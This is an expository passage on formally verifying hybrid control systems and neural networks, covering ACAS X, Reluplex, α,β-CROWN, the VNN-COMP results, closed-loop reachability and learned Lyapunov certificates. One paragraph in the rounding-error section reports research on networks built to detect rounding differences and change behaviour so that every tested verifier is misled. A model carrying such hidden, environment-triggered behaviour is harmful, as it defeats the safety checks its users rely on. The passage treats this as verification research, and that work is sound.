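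Finding a suitable function is the hard part. For linear systems, a solver can find a quadratic Lyapunov function by solving a linear matrix inequality. For nonlinear systems, engineers often guess a form with unknown coefficients and use software to search for their values. If a candidate fails, the system may still be safe, and another candidate may prove it. Some engineers also use barrier functions while a system is running, to correct commands that would make B positive.

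### When is it safe to accelerate?

The braking car never has to decide anything. A more realistic controller decides every half second whether to brake or accelerate, and a designer has to work out when accelerating is safe. André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for proofs of this kind. It describes a hybrid system as a short program, which for the car has the form

( ( (?C; a := 2) ∪ a := −5 ); motion )\*

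The sign ∪ means that the controller may choose either side. It can set the acceleration a to 2 m/s², but only if the test C succeeds, or it can brake at 5 m/s². The car then moves for at most half a second without reversing. The star means that all this can repeat any number of times. According to the theorem, if the car starts with enough room to brake, d is nonnegative after every run of the program.

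The test C is missing at first. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) regards requirements like C as the most valuable result besides the proof itself, because a sound proof cannot succeed until the designer has found them all.

The proof is by induction over the repetitions. A suitable inductive property is that the car can still stop in time:

d ≥ v²/10

At 20 m/s this requires 20²/10 = 40 metres. Braking preserves the property, as the barrier function showed. Accelerating for half a second from 20 m/s has these effects:

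- The speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s.
- The car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres.
- From 21 m/s, it then needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop.

The car must therefore have at least 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres left when it starts to accelerate. If the designer had used the 40-metre stopping distance as the test, a car could accelerate with 40 metres left and half a second later be travelling at 21 m/s with only 29.75 of the 44.1 metres it needs to stop.

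The same argument with letters gives the test for any speed v, braking deceleration b, acceleration A and decision interval ε:

d ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

A designer can use this formula to compare options. Deciding every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5 reduces the gap needed at 20 m/s from 54.35 to about 42.8 metres. The formula assumes exact measurements of distance and speed. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the measured gap has to be 2 metres larger.

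The program specifies only when the controller may accelerate, so the theorem covers every controller that respects the test, however it makes its choices. Platzer's group built the proof assistant KeYmaera X to check such proofs. Its soundness depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and members of the group and other researchers have verified the underlying logic in two other proof assistants.

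### The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The largest test of this approach involved ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the collision-avoidance system on airliners. ACAS X tells the pilot to change or keep the aircraft's vertical speed, for example to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute. It has to prevent near mid-air collisions without disturbing pilots unnecessarily. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

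ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. The designers computed the table backwards from possible collisions, somewhat as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but with probabilities instead of worst cases. Nobody wrote a rule that explains the entries, and no table could make every situation safe, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore worked out independently where each piece of advice is safe, proved those regions correct, and compared the table with them, instead of trying to prove the table itself correct.

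When the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The lowest path that follows the advice is a parabola followed by a straight line. An intruder is safe if it stays more than 100 feet below this path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, because any other way of following the advice takes the pilot's aircraft higher.

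Suppose the aircraft is flying level and meets an intruder head-on at the same height, with a closing speed of 800 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft has climbed 25t − 39 feet after t seconds, once it has reached the advised rate. It gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. In that time the two aircraft approach each other by about 4,440 feet, so the advice is safe only if they start more than about 4,940 feet apart.

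The researchers proved that if every piece of advice lies in its safe region, no near collision occurs, however often the advice changes. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The proof describes the safe region with a formula that refers to all future times, which cannot be used to check a table quickly. The team therefore also worked out the region's boundaries by hand and proved the two descriptions equivalent. The 2022 paper derives the boundaries automatically, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the equivalence to transfer the safety proof from one description to the other.

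The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 points at which the table stores scores, but left out one recently added piece of advice for encounters with several intruders. A point counted as a counterexample if it was outside the safe region for the table's advice but some other advice would have been safe. Assuming pilots take three seconds to react, 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3 per cent, were counterexamples. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points where no advice was provably safe.

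In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer version of the study, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) limited this check to the roughly 196 billion points where the system had not yet given any advice. They found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8 per cent of these points, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

Most of these counterexamples were not dangerous. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, but the safe regions assume that the pilot follows the first advice forever. The researchers therefore proved that larger regions are safe, in which the first advice may be unsafe on its own as long as later advice can correct it. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million. Some of those may also be harmless, because the proof does not show that every state outside the regions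 is dangerous.

One counterexample from the original check shows how the table could cause a near collision. An aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. An intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 25 feet per second, and the two will pass each other in 20 seconds. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft will be 560 feet above the intruder when they pass. But the table's advice is to stop climbing. A pilot who obeys at once levels off after climbing about 68 more feet and passes about 32 feet below the intruder, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time.

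The ACAS X developers had found this behaviour independently through simulation and were already correcting it. However, Jeannin and colleagues report that a similar counterexample in their 2015 study led the developers to improve how the system estimates the time until two aircraft meet. The developers also received encounters built from the counterexamples to use as difficult test cases.

Even a table without counterexamples would not have proved ACAS X safe. The model assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the system knows the exact positions of both aircraft. The comparison also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes to its scores during flight, for instance near the ground. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes the assumption about the intruder by modelling the encounter as a game in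 which the two pilots decide independently.

The comparison also leaves the states between the table's points unchecked. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at those points and picks the advice with the highest result. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so ACAS X picks "level off", which it would not choose at either point. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification. The problem is worse in experimental versions of ACAS Xu, the variant for drones, which replace the table with a neural network and so have no stored points to check.

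## Bounding the output of a neural network

The neural networks that replace the table in experimental versions of ACAS Xu accept any combination of distance, angle and speed, so a verifier has to determine which outputs are possible when the inputs lie within given ranges. A trained network is a fixed function, and the task is to bound its values over those ranges, without considering the aircraft's motion.

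Most of the networks that verifiers handle are stacks of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers v from the layer before it and computes

ReLU(Wv + b)

The matrix W and the list b contain the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The last layer usually has no ReLU.

### Why program verifiers struggle

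SLAM could verify a driver because the driver's correctness depended on a few facts, such as whether it held a lock, and those facts were visible in the source code. A network's source code is a few loops that multiply and add. Everything specific to the task is in the weights, and no single weight represents "an intruder is ahead". An abstraction tool therefore has no named variables to keep or drop, no modes to merge, and no invariant intended by a programmer.

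*Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts formal methods with neural networks. Formal methods mostly work on symbols with a precisely specified meaning, while neural networks come from statistical methods, and it is hard to understand how they reach their decisions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between symbolic and learned components a compromise, because symbolic ones are often easier to verify but learned ones typically scale better.

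An engineer can give a network's code to an ordinary software verifier, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that these tools don't scale well to large networks and seem to give many incorrect results in some settings.

The ReLUs are the only real branches in the code. Each has two cases, since its input is either negative or not. Once the case for each ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but it is not known in advance which ones.

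### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Until 2017, verification tools built for neural networks could handle only about 10 to 20 ReLUs or similar units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300. The test case was an early prototype of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, in which 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB replaced a table of more than 2 GB. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

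Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It first allows their values to violate the ReLU function, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into the two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, and after splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the algorithm often didn't need to split on any of the others.

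The researchers tested ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Intruder directly ahead (first version) | Never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
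| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

In the last case, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the specification.

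Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns any SAT problem of a standard form into a network. For example, with 0 for false and 1 for true, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

This is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in every other case. The outputs for n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses are true. Another ReLU for each input can exclude values between 0 and 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the ends of that range. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. As with SAT solvers, this doesn't determine how fast a verifier is on the networks people actually use.

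### Bound propagation on a small example

Most of today's leading verifiers first compute approximate bounds, which takes much less time than computing exact ones, and split the problem only when the approximate bounds are too loose. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − x, for x between −1 and 1, shows how this works. It equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true range is 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic computes a range for each operation in turn:

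1. x is between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1.
3. −x is between −1 and 1.
4. The sum of the last two is between −1 and 2.

The result is a valid over-approximation, but it is three times as wide as the true range. The upper bound of 2 would require ReLU(x) to be 1 while x is −1. Interval arithmetic allows this because it bounds the two terms separately, even though both contain the same x.

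Linear relaxation keeps the connection by enclosing ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. On this range,

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Subtracting x from all three parts gives

(α − 1)x ≤ f(x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The right-hand side is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1. The left-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals α − 1. With α = 0, the lower bound is −1, which is no better than before. With α = 1, the lower bound is 0, so the verifier has found the exact range.

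Splitting the range at 0 also makes the linear bounds exact, whatever the slope. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so f(x) is −x. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so the two terms cancel and f(x) is 0. Splitting helps interval arithmetic less, because on the positive half interval arithmetic still subtracts one range from another without accounting for the cancellation. Its overall result is therefore −1 to 1.

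Sometimes no slope is good enough. Take g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) on the same range, which is never negative. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so a lower bound on g needs an upper line for it, which is (x + 1)/4. This gives

g(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/4

The best slope is ¼, which gives a lower bound of −¼, while slopes of 0 and 1 give −½ and −1. A verifier therefore can't prove g(x) ≥ 0 with any slope, but it can after splitting the input range once at 0. On the negative half both ReLUs are 0, and on the positive half the same method gives g(x) ≥ x/2.

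### How α,β-CROWN works

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates these steps for networks with many layers. Li and colleagues explain that it starts from the output and works backwards. For a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU in the last layer with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain:

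F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c

The right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient takes its lowest allowed value and each input with a negative coefficient takes its highest. The lines that bound a ReLU depend on the range of its input, so the verifier first has to bound that range, using the same procedure. One pass of this procedure takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

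The full procedure has three stages:

1. The verifier searches for a counterexample by starting from many inputs and repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
2. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole input region. If these prove the property, it stops.
3. Otherwise it splits the region, computes bounds for each part, discards the parts where the property is proved and splits the rest again. It also keeps looking for counterexamples.

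The verifier chooses the slopes α by gradient ascent, raising the lower bound step by step with the same kind of method used to train networks. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The β in the name refers to a method for including each split's assumptions in the bounds.

Verifiers can split a problem in two ways. When the network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the verifier can halve the range of one input, usually the one with the largest product of coefficient and range. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel achieves little, so verifiers instead split on a ReLU, assuming that its input is negative in one branch and positive in the other. In both cases the parts are independent, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. This is a large advantage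 over general-purpose solvers, which make little use of such hardware. The same program can check Lyapunov conditions, because these are also inequalities over a region.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year, when eight teams entered. It won again in July 2026 against 12 other tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

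The overall share flatters the tools, because nearly a third of the problems concern one set of very small networks that classify sentences. The results of α,β-CROWN vary widely between sets:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for variants of a sentence | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten Reluplex properties | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
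| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

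Progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all 186 problems, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of the problems. For the traffic signs, the tools solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any network robust around any image.

The number of parameters only roughly predicts how hard a network is to bound. A ReLU whose input stays positive, or stays negative, over the whole region is exactly linear there and needs no relaxation. Most ReLUs stay linear under a tiny change to an image, even in a large network, which probably explains the result for VGG-16. The transformers are far smaller, but they also multiply and divide intermediate values, and the bounds for these operations are looser.

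Networks for driving and robotics can be much larger. OpenVLA, an openly available robot-control model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, has about 10 billion. The networks in the competition are also simplified. Its object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core and an input size of 52 by 52 pixels. Its transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

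Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. One of them labelled 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66 per cent both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 in each colour value. For changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57 and 35 per cent.

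### What a robustness proof covers

Most of the image problems ask for local robustness. For a given image x and a limit ε, the network must give the same label to every image x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

With ε = 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Small, deliberately chosen changes can make a network mislabel an image that looks the same to a person. Larger limits are harder to verify. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex proved robustness in six seconds with a limit of 0.01 but took four hours with a limit of 0.1.

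Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image. A car's camera will almost never record an image that close to one in the test set, so the proofs do not directly establish how the network behaves on the road. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove globally that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. This proof requires two copies of the network and must cover the whole input space, and they succeeded only on small networks.

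Local robustness also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that calls every image a stop sign is perfectly robust. Many ordinary changes to a scene, such as rain, a shadow or a slight turn of the camera, are large when measured pixel by pixel. One competition set models camera movement, but its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Bounding methods don't address the separate problem of stating what a network should do for every image of a pedestrian.

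The ACAS Xu properties are more informative because their inputs are physical quantities. "An intruder directly ahead" describes a region that an engineer can understand and that aircraft will enter. But each property concerns a single piece of advice, so proving it doesn't show that an aircraft following the network's advice avoids a collision.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Bound propagation assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers.

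Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers bound the ideal network, whereas the one in use rounds after each operation. A proof may therefore not hold for the network in use, even if the verifier accounts for its own rounding. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

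Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such rounding differences and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because it would only have described the ideal network, without rounding, more precisely. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the output very little, so a proof with a comfortable margin is likely to hold for the network as it runs. These deliberate attacks matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier.

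Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets points, but the result no longer counts against tools that claimed a proof.

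Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. As in model checking, a false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample.

The scoring therefore cannot always distinguish a proof from a good guess. SobolBox declares that a property holds when extensive sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes this method as unsound, yet the tool got full marks on two sets of problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may be right, but it gave wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer set's designers had already removed most images with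 known counterexamples.

Some test sets contain problems whose answers are known in advance. One consists of networks built from random SAT problems, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Another contains counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find, and α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from this set. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as the hardware competition already does. Such proofs would expose bugs in a verifier, but they would apply to the deployed network only if they also modelled its rounding.

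## Proving stability and safety with a neural network in the loop

A bound on a network's output holds only for the set of inputs used to compute it. In a closed loop, that output changes the plant's state, which becomes the network's next input. To verify such a loop, a tool can bound the commands the network may give, use the equations of motion to compute the set of states the plant could reach next, and repeat this at every step. Alternatively, it can find a certificate, which avoids this step-by-step calculation.

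### Why the bounds grow

Suppose a network controls the gap to the car in front. When the error in the gap is e metres, the network outputs u = −0.5e, and the next error is e + u. The error therefore halves at every step. If it starts between −1 and 1, it is within a millimetre of zero after ten steps.

A verifier that stores only ranges gets a very different result. It correctly finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but it doesn't record which command goes with which error. It therefore has to allow e = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the network gives that command only when e = −1. The computed range for the next error is then −1.5 to 1.5. Every further step multiplies the range by 1.5, and after ten steps it is −58 to 58. This resembles the wrapping effect, except that the lost relationship is between state and command.

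Linear bounds on the network preserve this relationship. If the verifier can show that u is always within 0.05 of −0.5e, the next error is at most half the old one plus 0.05, and after ten steps the range is about −0.1 to 0.1.

In practice the bounding error grows with the range, because a straight line fits a curved function less well over a wider interval. Suppose each step turns a range of ±r into ±(0.5r + 0.4r²). After ten steps, an initial r of 1.2 shrinks to 0.23, but an initial r of 1.3 grows to 35. The loop is equally stable in both cases, but the proof fails when the starting set is slightly too large.

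Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, traced such a collapse on TORA, a standard test problem in which a network steadies a moving cart. They made the set of starting states 82 times as wide as in the published problem and compared a standard method with their own. Through the fifth command, the standard method's computed set of reachable states was at most 1.1 times as wide as theirs. By the ninth it was 3.6 times as wide, and at the tenth it passed the size at which they count a proof as lost. Their own set stayed below that size but was about eight times as wide as the true one.

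### Keeping state and command connected

A Taylor model describes a quantity by a polynomial and an error interval. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, define it as a pair (p, I) such that the true value always lies in p(x) + I. In reachability analysis, x is usually the starting state. In the example of the gap, the command and the error are then both polynomials in the starting error e₀:

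u = −0.5e₀ + [−0.05, 0.05]

e + u = 0.5e₀ + [−0.05, 0.05]

The e₀ terms partly cancel, which two separate ranges cannot do. The intervals never cancel. When a tool multiplies two Taylor models, the new interval is

Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂

where Int(p) is the range of the polynomial. If both polynomials range from −2 to 2 and both intervals are ±0.1, the product has an interval of ±0.41. Long calculations therefore accumulate error even when the polynomials are accurate.

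Taylor models suit equations of motion, while verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which bound a network by linear functions, suit networks. Several tools combine the two, but they usually turn the Taylor model into a box before each evaluation of the network, which discards the dependence that the Taylor model preserved. DiffReach, the tool in Shen and Chou (2026), *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, avoids this conversion. It requires the network's lower and upper linear bounds to have equal slopes, which gives them the same form as a Taylor model with a linear polynomial, c + Az + I. DiffReach can then pass the result straight back to the equations of motion.

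Star sets are another remedy. A star set contains all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each α lies between −1 and 1. When a star set reaches a ReLU, a tool can split it in two, adding the inequality "this input is negative" to one copy and "this input is positive" to the other. The split is exact, but each ReLU can double the number of sets, so tools often use an approximation instead.

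Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the coefficients α. For example, the points (α, α²) form part of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope can enclose but not represent exactly. The state and command share the same coefficients, so the set still preserves the link between each state and its command.

All these tools must approximate functions that are not polynomials, such as the smooth activations in some networks. The usual choice is a Taylor series, which is most accurate at the middle of the range. Xie and Alanwar use 1/(1 + 25x²) to show how inaccurate this can be. Its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −1/5 and 1/5. On the range from −1 to 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 with its error interval gives an enclosure about 30 million times as wide as the true set of values. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole range, gives one only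 1.3 times as wide.

The advantage in closed loops was much smaller. With degree-4 polynomials, the largest starting sets the Chebyshev method could handle were 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor method's on systems that were not purely polynomial. Some of these ratios were higher before Xie and Alanwar tightened the Taylor method's error bounds. The Chebyshev method doesn't help with ReLU networks, whose activations are piecewise linear.

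Tools can also split the starting set and verify each part separately. Shen and Chou tested this on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with a neural controller, over a horizon five times as long as in their main tests. Without splitting, the computed set grew without limit for 42 per cent of the trajectories. Splitting the ranges for roll, pitch and yaw reduced this to 24 per cent. Where the computed set stayed bounded, its median volume was still about six times that of a set obtained by dense sampling.

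### Working backwards from the goal

Forward analysis computes the sets of states a system can reach at each step up to the deadline, and errors accumulate from one step to the next. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by combining it with backward analysis. FABRIC works forward from the starting states for most of the steps, works backward from the goal and the unsafe states for the rest, and compares the sets where the two analyses meet.

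Disturbances require two backward sets. Suppose the next error is 0.5e + w, where e is the current error and the disturbance w is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the goal is an error of at most 0.3. The system is certain to reach the goal in one step from any error up to 0.4 (the "must" set), and reaches it for some disturbances from any error up to 0.8 (the "may" set). To prove that the system reaches its goal, the forward set has to lie inside the goal's "must" set. To prove that it stays safe, the forward set has to avoid the "may" set of the unsafe states, and no earlier forward set may contain an unsafe state.

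Proving safety requires an over-approximation of the "may" set of the unsafe states, while proving that the system reaches its goal requires an under-approximation of the "must" set of the goal.

A network is hard to run backwards because many inputs can give the same output. FABRIC therefore starts with the whole region in which the system operates. It solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the system could reach the target in the next few steps. These values define a smaller box, where the bounds on the network and the equations are tighter. Repeating the calculation on this box shrinks it again. In a benchmark about turning an aircraft to a chosen orientation, the repetitions reduced the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

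To find a "must" set, one version of the method samples points from the larger box and keeps those that lead into the goal. It then finds a large box among them and uses forward analysis to prove that every state in it reaches the goal. Because the sampling only suggests a candidate box, an unlucky sample can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

### The ARCH benchmarks

The test problems come from the ARCH competition, an annual comparison of verification tools with a category for neural-network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues trained new networks for three of its problems, with half, equal and double the number of neurons in the competition's own controllers. The table gives their results for the largest networks. FABRIC needs two runs, one for reaching the goal and one for avoiding unsafe states, and the last column gives their total.

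| System | State variables | Time covered | Largest network | Forward analysis only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 2 seconds | 3 layers of 200 | 3 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 seconds | 1 layer of 1,000 | 49 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 1 second | 3 layers of 128 | 2.0 hours | 4.1 hours |

Working from both ends clearly helped only for the car, which has the most steps (50). FABRIC used 47 forward steps and three backward ones for it, since a backward step usually takes longer. For the aircraft, FABRIC was up to 1.75 times faster at proving that the system avoids unsafe states, but slower at proving that it reaches the goal.

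These times are for small sets of starting states. In the car problem, each position coordinate varies by 0.05, the angle by 0.01 radians and the speed by 0.01. Covering a square of starting positions with sides of length 1 would require 400 such sets. At 13 minutes each, they would take about 88 hours and cover only one narrow range of angles and speeds.

Some published problems are no longer hard enough to distinguish between methods. Xie and Alanwar ran the competition's TORA problem with two networks and its adaptive cruise control problem with one. All their methods proved the required properties, and the Taylor and Chebyshev sets agreed to eight significant digits. Differences appeared only after Xie and Alanwar enlarged the starting sets.

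Both studies verify equations that advance in discrete steps, so their guarantees do not cover motion between steps. At its starting speed of about 1.5, the model car moves 0.3 units per step, and the unsafe region is a square only 0.4 wide. A real car could cut across a corner of this square between two steps without violating the theorem. Xie and Alanwar explain that covering continuous motion also requires bounds on the error of the discrete equations and on the motion within each step. DiffReach computes sets for continuous motion directly.

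### Lyapunov functions for learned controllers

The step-by-step methods prove nothing about what happens after the last step. A Lyapunov function can prove stability for all time.

Li and colleagues explain how to state its conditions for α,β-CROWN, which accepts only boxes as input regions. Suppose an unstable plant with a one-neuron controller follows

e′ = 1.2e − tanh(e)

where tanh is a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. The command can never be stronger than 1, so errors beyond about 5 keep growing. If V = e², a check that V falls everywhere between −6 and 6 therefore fails, although the controller works well for smaller errors.

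The remedy is to require the decrease only where V is below some level ρ. Let g(x) be the state that follows x. For every x in the box, at least one of these must be true:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is also in the box.

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast V must fall. In the example, ρ = 16 and κ = 0.09 satisfy the condition, which proves that every error between −4 and 4 shrinks to zero. The requirement that g(x) stay in the box matters when there are several state variables, because the set V(x) < ρ may then extend beyond the box, where the verifier has checked nothing.

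A similar condition covers disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, and ν/κ is no larger than ρ, the state never leaves the verified set, though it may not settle at the target. With ρ = 16 and κ = 0.1, the condition allows a disturbance to add up to 1.6 to V at every step.

V and its change are both zero at the target, so even a tiny error in the bounds there prevents a proof. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues exclude a small set around the target. They then prove that every trajectory from the larger verified set enters the small one and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target. The proof also requires the motion to point inwards wherever the verified set touches the edge of the box.

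Barrier functions work in much the same way. Let h(x) be a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states. The earlier barrier condition didn't let the margin shrink at all. Li and colleagues use a weaker one,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

which lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink at up to 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre at only 1 metre per second. A system that starts with a positive margin therefore never becomes unsafe.

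### Training the controller and its certificate together

A controller trained only for performance may have no certificate that a verifier can confirm. Researchers therefore often train one network for the controller together with another for the Lyapunov or barrier function. Training on random samples isn't enough, because a single violation anywhere in the region invalidates the proof.

Counterexample-guided synthesis deals with this by training both networks on sampled states, searching for states that violate the certificate's conditions, and retraining with those states added to the data. Once the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that the conditions hold throughout the region. If it finds another violation, training resumes. The method resembles CEGAR, except that it uses counterexamples to change the controller rather than to refine a model of a fixed program.

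The last step can fail even when no violations remain. Suppose the certificate's condition holds with a margin of 0.1 everywhere, but the verifier's lower bound on the margin is −0.2. The verifier can then prove the condition only by splitting the region, perhaps into a very large number of parts. Li and colleagues report that counterexample-guided synthesis often produces networks that are hard to verify for this reason, and that the method typically needs specially designed starting weights.

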